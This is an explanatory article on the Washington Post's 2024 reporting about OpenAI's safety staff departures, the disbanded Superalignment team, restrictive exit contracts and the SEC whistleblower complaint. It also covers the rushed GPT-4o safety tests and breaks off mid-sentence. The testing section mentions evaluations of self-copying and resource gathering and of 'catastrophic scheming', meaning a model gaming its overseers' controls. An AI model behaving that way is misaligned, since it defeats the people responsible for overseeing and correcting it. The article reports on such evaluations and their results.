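# The Washington Post's coverage of OpenAI safety staff departures in 2024

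## Who left OpenAI in 2024 and how the Post reported it

In 2024 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, lost many of the people it had hired to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. They included both leaders of its Superalignment team, which was responsible for controlling future AI far more capable than humans. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of their resignations. The Washington Post covered the exits in June, in a story about an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. In July it reported on the contracts that kept former staff silent and on the hurried safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o. The Sun Journal also ran the GPT-4o story.

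### The board, Altman and the Superalignment team

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. De Vynck, Tiku and Verma wrote in *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (2023) that its purpose was to build superhuman AI safely and keep it away from corporations and foreign adversaries. In 2019 the lab created a for-profit subsidiary, which capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed both and could fire the chief executive.

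The board used that power to remove Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who was both chief scientist and a board member, told him on a video call. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told the Post that Altman's push to commercialise the technology had clashed with Sutskever's worries about the company's commitment to safety. But De Vynck and colleagues also obtained a memo to staff in which the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, ruled out safety practices as a reason for the decision and blamed "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board."

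Altman returned before the month ended. Fortune (2024) later recounted that employees had rebelled, Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part, and directors from technology and business had replaced most of the board members who voted Altman out. Sutskever lost his board seat but kept his job, at least officially.

That job included leading the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI formed the team in July 2023 to work on the hardest version of the problem, in which the system is smarter than the people trying to steer it, and said it had no solution. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute here means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, later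 examined what became of the pledge.

### From February to May 2024

William Saunders, a manager on the Superalignment team, left in February. In posts on the web forum LessWrong, he declined to say why. In April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher and ally of Sutskever. According to Fast Company Middle East, the news site The Information reported that the company accused them of leaking. Aschenbrenner has disputed the reason. Lists of OpenAI's safety departures usually include these two firings alongside the resignations, which makes the lists somewhat harder to interpret because the two men did not choose to leave. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) described a similar dispute in October 2026, in which three dismissed employees said that OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about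 safety or for working with outside researchers, and the company answered that they had mishandled sensitive information.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022, also left in April 2024. He told the news site Vox the following month that he left because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term for AI that matches the abilities of the human mind. OpenAI's stated goal is to build it.

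Then the two team leaders went within hours of each other. Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Leike followed with a post on X of two words, "I resigned", and Fortune (2024) asked the next morning whether OpenAI's safety team was slowly hollowing out. (Kahn's article dates Leike's resignation to the Friday of that week. Friday was the day Leike explained it.)

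Fortune (2024) contrasted their public statements. Sutskever said he was confident that the company would make AGI "both safe and beneficial" and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally, which turned out to be a new company, Safe Superintelligence. In posts on 17 May, Leike said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over priorities and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Almost every outlet quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

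His complaint went well beyond his own team's budget. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed subjects he thought it was neglecting, including security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society. He did not name Altman. He ended with an appeal to the colleagues he was leaving, telling them he believed they could change the culture.

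Sutskever's expression of confidence probably shouldn't count for much against this. OpenAI was then asking departing employees to sign an exit agreement that forbade criticism, so a warm farewell is poor evidence that the person leaving was content, though it doesn't suggest they were unhappy either. Sutskever had helped remove Altman six months earlier and may have had several reasons to leave. Of the two, only Leike said publicly that safety was the reason.

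Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint note on Saturday 18 May. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) treated the note as a reassurance forced by the departures. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike, cited the company's work on releasing GPT-4 safely and the framework it had adopted in 2023 for judging catastrophic risks, and accepted that safety work would have to grow with the stakes of each new model. They also wrote that they did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Kahn read the note as a shift in emphasis from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful models to testing the models OpenAI was currently developing. Altman and Brockman did not address the shortage of compute, the one complaint of Leike's that anyone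 could check against a public promise.

### The end of the team and the missing compute

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Wired and other outlets confirmed this on 17 May, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its other research teams. The two accounts are compatible, since the researchers kept their jobs and some of the research may well have continued. But OpenAI no longer had a group working only on this problem, or one that could hold the company to its 20% compute pledge.

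*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a log of events that a LessWrong user updated through the week, named John Schulman, another cofounder, as the likely new head of the work. It also quoted a TechCrunch report in which a team member said OpenAI had often refused the team's requests for compute.

Four days later Fortune published a much fuller version. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which the company reset every quarter, and its share of that was far smaller. Researchers could also request extra "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings, but leaders routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that other executives,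 including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant, and one of Kahn's sources conceded that nobody had ever told the team. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year adding up to 20%, or even 1% or 2% for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the ten-month-old team very little without breaking its promise, and it failed to deliver only in that it closed the team before most of the compute was due. The refusals are harder to excuse, because a company that meant to reach 20% eventually had little reason to keep rejecting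 requests from a team so far below that figure.

The evidence for the refusals is fairly good. Leike complained about compute under his own name, and two outlets found people who said the same, though their sources may overlap. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the OpenAI equity they had already earned. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to his questions.

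His sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that access to compute got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, while one said that the team had been short of compute from the start. The timing affects how far the events of November 2023 can explain the departures. If the five are right, the team suffered because Sutskever had lost his influence. The sources said that he did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement, and without him the team had nobody with the standing to fight for its budget. But OpenAI was already neglecting the pledge while Sutskever sat on the board if the sixth source is right.

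### Departures after May

Leike went to Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI executives had founded. Schulman joined him there in August, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. He added that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, so his exit looks less like a protest over safety than Leike's does.

Later that month Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left. Besides Schulman, Sutskever and Leike, the magazine named Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. The names make the claim partly checkable, but the proportion is less reliable because it depends on who counts as AGI safety staff. Kokotajlo had also left four months earlier and was a declared critic of the company.

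By 24 October, Fortune (2024) was writing that it "had become clear" by August that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. The magazine presented Kokotajlo's estimate as fact and applied it to a broader group than he had described.

The departure of Miles Brundage, who had led a group advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, prompted the October article. Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and OpenAI disbanded the group. Murati had resigned in September. Fortune described her as often having to settle arguments between researchers who put safety first and commercial staff, which fits with what Kahn's sources had said about her role in decisions about compute.

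### The Post's story of 4 June 2024

On the morning of 4 June, between Leike's resignation and Schulman's, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter. The Post published Verma and Tiku's (2024) story about the letter on its website at 10:11 a.m. and updated it two hours later. Other papers also carried the story, including Stars and Stripes, which covers the US military.

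The signatories warned that AI could deepen inequality, spread misinformation and, if systems became autonomous, cause deaths on a large scale. They thought companies could reduce these risks but had "strong financial incentives" to avoid oversight. They argued that because governments regulated AI only loosely, employees were best placed to hold the companies to account, but those employees had signed broad confidentiality agreements. Whistleblower laws, they said, mainly protect people who report something illegal, and no law yet covered most of what worried the signatories. An employee who saw a serious but legal danger could therefore have no safe way to report it.

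They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- to make and enforce no agreement that prohibits criticism over risks;
- to set up an anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise concerns;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- to refrain from retaliating against people who share confidential information to raise an alarm "after other processes have failed."

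Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed the letter, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Verma and Tiku connected the letter to what they called OpenAI's "staff exodus". They wrote that many critics had seen the departures of Sutskever and Leike "as a rebuke of company leaders", and that some employees argued those leaders chased profit at the expense of safety. The reporters carefully attributed these interpretations to critics and employees. They also grouped Sutskever and Leike together as examples and quoted neither man's own explanation. Someone who read only this story would not have learned that Sutskever had professed confidence in OpenAI, or that Leike had complained specifically about compute and priorities.

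The Post quoted one of the people who had left, Kokotajlo, who said in a statement that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", especially in pursuing AGI. He said OpenAI and others had adopted a "move fast and break things" approach, the opposite of what such a powerful and poorly understood technology needed. He had told Vox something similar in May.

As background, the Post returned to Altman's removal. It had reported in December 2023 that senior leaders at OpenAI raised fears of retaliation by Altman before the board acted, so the concern behind the letter's fourth principle was not new at the company. The Post also quoted Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him. "He gave us inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes", Toner had told a podcast in May, adding that the board could not judge how well those processes worked.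 Her account seems to conflict with Lightcap's memo, but both can be true, because her complaint was that Altman had not been candid, including about safety.

The story drew on the letter, Kokotajlo's statement, a podcast, the Post's earlier reporting and a company comment. It had no anonymous insiders or internal documents of its own, so most of it is easy to verify and little of it was exclusive. *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, the version of Verma and Tiku's story printed in the Spokesman-Review of Spokane, begins with employees of "prominent artificial intelligence companies" in general. The first sentence of the updated version on the Post's site singles out OpenAI.

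Anthropic and Google did not immediately reply to the reporters. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology." In the remark the Post printed, she neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. The first was directly relevant to the exit agreements OpenAI had been giving departing staff.

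## The contracts that kept former staff silent

Many people called OpenAI's exit agreement an NDA, but it did a lot more than protect secrets. The disputes of 2024 involved four different things:

- A nondisclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal confidential information. It leaves people free to criticise the company on the basis of what is already public.
- A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, whether or not the criticism reveals a secret.
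- A clawback is the company's taking back or cancelling of vested equity, a stake that the employee has already earned. It is a penalty, and it makes the other promises expensive to refuse or break.
- A waiver of whistleblower rights is a promise to give up protections or rewards that the law offers to people who report wrongdoing to the authorities.

On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper broke the story of OpenAI's threat to claw back equity, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She published the documents on 22 May. The Post appears to have added no reporting of its own on the clawback that month. Its exclusive on 13 July was mainly about whistleblower rights.

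### One exit, step by step

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units" of a holding company, Aestas Management Company. The units vested over time, and employees assumed, as people at startups generally do, that they would keep their vested equity. But the agreements granting the units required anyone who left to sign a release of claims. An employee who noticed this requirement could easily have taken it for a routine promise not to sue.

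The condition took effect when someone resigned. In a letter to one departing employee, whose name is missing from the published copy, OpenAI (2024) wrote that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. But the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. According to Vox, when one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative insisted on the seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity."

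The release required the employee to do several things:

- give up legal claims against OpenAI, including claims over retaliation and whistleblowing;
- keep the terms of the release secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family;
- obtain the chief operating officer's written consent before disclosing "proprietary information", a category that included the company's policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies";
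- make no disparaging or derogatory statement to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".

The ban on criticism had no end date, so Piper described it as lasting for the rest of a person's life. It also covered criticism of OpenAI's directors, officers and equity holders, and it made no exception for criticism that was true. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. The published release bans disclosing its terms and does not expressly mention disclosing its existence, though few people would have wanted to risk relying on that difference.

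In exchange for signing the release, employees kept their vested units. It offered no severance pay or other new benefit, so OpenAI was in effect paying them with their own property. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

Even after a former employee signed, OpenAI could recover the equity and its legal costs if it could show that they had broken the agreement. A critical remark years later could therefore put the equity at risk.

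After one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI warned him in new documents that he would be unable to take part in future "tender events". Because OpenAI was private, holders could not sell their units on a stock market and had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Someone shut out of every sale would still own the units but might never get any money for them. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning.

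Kokotajlo refused to sign and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by a separate confidentiality agreement that staff signed when they joined. Jacob Hilton said in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that he had signed about a year earlier "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity." Most people also signed, according to Vox.

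### What OpenAI's leaders knew

OpenAI did not respond to Piper before the first article appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality."

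On 18 May, Sam Altman repeated on X that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it. He apologised and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

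The documents that Vox published four days after Altman's apology complicated these accounts. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023. Under those documents, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce the holdings of anyone it fired to zero and decide who could sell in a tender offer. OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked whether the signatures contradicted Altman's statement.

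Altman's signature shows that he approved the provisions but doesn't show that he read them. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, so he may well have been telling the truth. It is much harder to believe that OpenAI as a company did not know, because Kwon had signed a short letter that stated the condition in plain English, and staff were pressing it on people by email in the spring of 2024.

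OpenAI's claim that it never took back vested equity is more plausible. Vox reported no case of the company carrying out the threat. Kokotajlo believed he had given up his units, but he left in April, so the 60 days in the standard letter could not have run out by 18 May, when Altman promised that nobody would lose equity for refusing to sign. Still, the threat could silence people even if OpenAI never acted on it.

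On 22 May OpenAI said it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The company wrote to former staff on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the change freed most of them, and OpenAI told them it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. Hilton posted about his agreement on 24 May.

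Piper called the change a huge step forward but wanted OpenAI to promise never to exclude critics from selling their equity. A spokesperson had told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

### The Post's exclusive of 13 July

In July the dispute shifted from public criticism to what employees could tell the government. Pranshu Verma, Cat Zakrzewski and Nitasha Tiku reported in The Washington Post (2024) that whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. The reporters had obtained a seven-page letter about the complaint, addressed to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. It came from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate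 the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* credited the Post as the first to report on the letter.

The whistleblowers filed their complaint with the SEC in June and attached copies of contracts. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with the letter urging the SEC to act. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from his firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, did not clearly separate the letter from the complaint, but also said that the complaint's details had to remain confidential. So the Post's main document was a lawyer's summary of the contracts, written to persuade a regulator. The reporters also interviewed Kohn and one of the whistleblowers, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

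Readers can partly check the whistleblowers' four allegations against the release that Vox published, though that document may not be one of the contracts the SEC received.

Their first allegation was that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The published release only partly supports this. Its nondisparagement paragraph does not mention the SEC, but another paragraph lets the employee file charges with any state or federal agency and give it information.

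The second allegation was that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The release required written consent to disclose proprietary information, and that paragraph had no exception for regulators. OpenAI could point to the general permission to talk to agencies, but that permission applied to the release, which left the separate confidentiality agreement from the start of employment in force. An employee without a lawyer could reasonably have been unsure which document governed.

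The third allegation was that OpenAI made employees keep the agreements confidential even though the agreements broke securities law. If so, the secrecy could have stopped an employee from showing a regulator the evidence. The published release did require secrecy, except for disclosures required by law and certain "protected rights".

The published text best supports the remaining allegation, that OpenAI made staff waive compensation meant for whistleblowers. When a person's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. OpenAI let departing employees take part in government investigations but had them give up any "monetary or other recovery" from claims an agency pursued on their behalf. The company might argue that this waiver did not cover SEC awards, which come from the agency's own fund.

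Kohn also told the Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported violations to federal authorities. The published release provides for damages and the recovery of equity but does not mention prosecution, so Kohn may have been describing another contract.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to:

- make OpenAI produce every employment, severance and investor agreement containing a nondisclosure clause;
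- make it tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC anonymously;
- fine the company for "each improper agreement";
- direct it to undo the "chilling effect" of its past practices.

In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), the lawyer said the complaint also sought an investigation of any misconduct the contracts might have scared employees out of reporting.

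OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong answered that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that the company had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. Neither point addressed the waiver of awards or the requirement for consent in contracts people had already signed.

These allegations could be true even if OpenAI never cancelled any units. Under the clawback provision, former staff risked losing their units if they spoke to anyone, including journalists. OpenAI had admitted that the provision existed and apologised. The SEC complaint concerned communication with the government, and OpenAI did not admit to breaking the law. SEC rules would have protected a former employee who told the SEC that OpenAI had misled its investors, but one who told a newspaper that the company neglected safety could have breached the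 nondisparagement clause without that protection.

The Post opened its article with the whistleblowers' allegation that OpenAI had illegally stopped employees from warning regulators about grave risks to humanity. The allegation is broader than the rule at issue, which protects reports of possible securities violations. A dangerous AI model is not in itself a securities violation, although lying to investors about its safety could be one.

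### Whether the SEC's rule applies to OpenAI

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* states that "no person" may act to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The wording does not distinguish between publicly traded companies and private ones such as OpenAI.

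In September 2023 the SEC applied the rule to Monolith Resources, a private clean technology company in Nebraska with 236 employees. Monolith's separation agreements let people file charges with government agencies but made them give up any money an agency might award them. The law firm Wiley wrote in *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023) that only 22 agreements contained the clause. Monolith paid $225,000, although the SEC had no evidence that the company had enforced the clause or that the clause had stopped anyone from contacting the agency. Benjamin Calitri, a lawyer at Kohn's firm, wrote in *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* that the SEC had never used the rule against a private company that was neither a broker nor an investment adviser until this case.

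The Monolith case is close to OpenAI's. Both companies let former staff talk to agencies but asked them to give up money, and the SEC objected to Monolith's clause because it removed an incentive to report. OpenAI's defence that it never took anyone's equity would not help much, since Monolith had not enforced its clause either. Fixing the contracts might not be enough either. The whistleblowers pointed out in their letter that the SEC had sanctioned the contractor KBR in 2015 even though KBR agreed to correct its wording.

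But the SEC noted that Monolith settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court ruled on the agency's reading of the rule in that case. Keith Paul Bishop, a lawyer, questioned in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* whether such a broadly worded rule can apply to everyone. That doubt is probably weaker for OpenAI than for many private companies, because OpenAI had outside investors and gave its staff equity.

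A fine the size of Monolith's would hardly affect OpenAI, which was worth about $80 billion in May 2024. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who had won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, told the Post that employers accept the risk of litigation because leaks can cost them far more. That may be why the whistleblowers asked for a separate fine for each agreement.

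### What followed

Kohn said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. In Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024), an SEC representative said the agency does not comment on whether such submissions exist. No public SEC action against OpenAI over the contracts appears to have followed, so the claim that OpenAI broke the law remains an allegation. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported that ten state attorneys general asked the SEC in May 2026 to vet OpenAI's filings before its expected stock market listing because they were concerned about Altman's personal investments.

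Five senators asked Altman about the employee agreements on 22 July, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Massachusetts Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) also raised the threat to vested equity in a letter to Altman that summer.

Grassley (2024) wrote on 1 August, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI's and requested records. He set a deadline of 15 August for three questions:

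- whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements;
- how many requests from employees to disclose information to federal authorities it had received since 2023, and whether it had allowed each disclosure;
- how many SEC investigations it had faced over the same period.

The second question was the most useful, because the answer could show whether the consent requirement had ever blocked a report. Grassley cited the Post's stories of 12 and 13 July as grounds for concern. The 13 July story drew on the letter his office had supplied, so his citing it does not independently confirm the allegations.

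Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would prohibit retaliation against people who reported AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public, and it would bar employers from using contracts to waive those protections. It went further than the SEC's rule because it covered dangers even if they did not involve securities or break the law. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

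California acted sooner, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Its whistleblower provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced AI models may no longer use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a company's staff. It also does not give them a right to take concerns to the press.

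## The Post's report that GPT-4o's safety tests were rushed

On 12 July 2024, a day before its exclusive on the SEC complaint, the Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to launch the model on schedule in May. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski wrote the story.

### What OpenAI was testing for

The preparedness team, which was separate from the Superalignment team, ran these tests to measure what OpenAI's newest models could already do. It followed the rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which OpenAI had published the previous December. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply them.

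OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or severely harm many people, or do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The team looked for such risks in four areas:

- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- persuasion;
- autonomy, meaning a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself or improve itself without people.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. A model would rate medium if it gave experts meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and high if it gave such help to anyone who had taken an introductory biology course. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated high after it added safeguards.

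The results then went to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, which weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI's leaders appointed the group's members and made the final decision. They could decide without consulting the group, although the board could overrule them. The framework committed OpenAI to testing before, during and after training, but set no minimum time for the tests or for the group's review.

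OpenAI and other AI companies had also made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "red-team" major new models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, and to use both outside experts and their own staff. They also agreed to publish reports on their safety evaluations, but they did not agree to spend any particular length of time on testing. The commitments on testing and reporting covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that then included GPT-4.

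### What the Post's sources said

Three people familiar with the matter told the reporters that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. They spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. According to the version in the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before testing had begun. One of the three said the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process." The reporters wrote that many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

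The most detailed account of the tests came from a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously. He said he had realised time would be tight and had raised this in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati. They agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming.

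A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that it could start work as soon as it received the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The representative said that top executives had fully supported the team and that a week was enough to complete the tests. But he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it", and said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

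OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners on safety but acknowledged that its teams had found the launch stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The company would allow more time in future.

The one-week figure is reliable because the representative confirmed it even though it embarrassed his employer. The two sides disagreed about whether a week was acceptable. The Post quoted nobody who said the team had skipped a test or missed a specific danger, and it did not say whether any of its three critical sources had worked on the evaluations.

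The party is weaker evidence than it sounds. Companies plan launch events in advance, and the fallback plan would have let OpenAI launch another version of GPT-4o if the newest one had done badly. But that plan would have helped only if someone had noticed a bad result in time, and the advisory group had little time to look for one.

The Post also quoted Jan Leike's parting complaint about "shiny products" and a podcast in which William Saunders described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Neither man was talking specifically about the GPT-4o tests. Saunders had left in February, before they took place, and Leike had run a different team.

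### What had failed

The Post's headline, as Warren and Trahan later cited it, was *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*. One person in the story said that OpenAI had failed "at the process". Nobody in it said that GPT-4o had failed a safety test, though a hurried reader could easily conclude that from the headline.

There is little evidence that GPT-4o was unsafe in the sense OpenAI was testing for. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, rated the model's overall risk as medium, which was low enough for release. A model's overall rating is that of its riskiest category, which for GPT-4o was persuasion.

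| Category | Rating before safeguards | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Its political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but did better in 3 of 12 cases |
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, it solved 19% at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
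| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Low | It scored 69% on automated questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting related to biological risks |
| Autonomy | Low | It completed some steps of tasks involving copying itself and gathering resources, but succeeded in none of 100 trials |

Two outside groups that test AI for dangerous abilities reached similarly reassuring conclusions. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in GPT-4o's ability to carry out long tasks independently. Apollo Research thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming", which means gaming its overseers' controls with disastrous results. But OpenAI worked with both groups after it had released the text version, so their findings could not have stopped that launch.

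The ratings in the table are OpenAI's own, and the company published the detailed results almost three months after the launch. It did not say how much of the testing took place in the disputed week. Still, GPT-4o failed nearly every hacking challenge above high-school level, and a high rating for cybersecurity would have required it to attack well-defended targets without human help. It was so far from that level that another week of testing probably wouldn't have changed the result.

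It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke a commitment. More than 100 outside red teamers worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June, according to the system card, and OpenAI eventually published its report. So it did most of what the White House commitments specifically asked for, although some of the red-teaming came after the May launch. The last phase tested the voice mode, which OpenAI had held back.

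OpenAI could also have argued that the commitments did not cover GPT-4o, since the model only matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, though it was better at vision and audio. Held instead told the Post that the company had tested the model to comply with the commitments. In 2025, when researchers raised concerns about another model, GPT-4.1, OpenAI did cite the limit on which models the commitments covered, CyberScoop reported.

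A week of hurried evaluations fits poorly with the White House's request for a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", but it doesn't clearly violate the wording of that request or OpenAI's own framework, which left the timing to the company. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their internal policies. GPT-4o also illustrates how a company can follow a policy and still rush its tests if the policy doesn't address timing.

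The Post later made a stronger claim. In an August story, which the Portland Press Herald carried as *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), it described OpenAI's speed as "undermining a July 2023 safety pledge to the White House". In July, the reporters had mentioned both the pledge and the hurried tests but had not stated that the tests undermined the pledge. The August story contained no new evidence about the tests to justify the change.

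The charge that the process was bad has much better support. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date, and the safety team had to fit its work around it. GPT-4o was probably tested for more than the single week, since OpenAI described evaluations throughout training followed by "a final sweep before model launch". But the last round matters most, because it is the best chance to test the version that the public will use. If that version had been dangerous, the advisory group would have had very little time to interpret the results and persuade the leaders to act.

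Outsiders would have struggled to learn this from OpenAI's public description of its procedures. Eight days after the launch, OpenAI wrote in a safety update that the group "reviews model capability reports and makes recommendations ahead of deployment." The Post's main contribution was to show how little time the group had to do that for GPT-4o.

Contemporary coverage didn't always distinguish the testing process from the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggested that either OpenAI was reckless or its managers privately thought fears about current AI were exaggerated. The preparedness representative's account suggests a more ordinary explanation, that managers expected the model to pass and so didn't want to move the date. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4o's voice features for more safety tests, which shows that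 it was sometimes willing to hold back part of a product.

### The senators' letters

Ten days after the story appeared, five US senators (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Sam Altman twelve questions and asked for answers by 13 August. Several concerned the computing pledge and the exit agreements. On testing, they asked:

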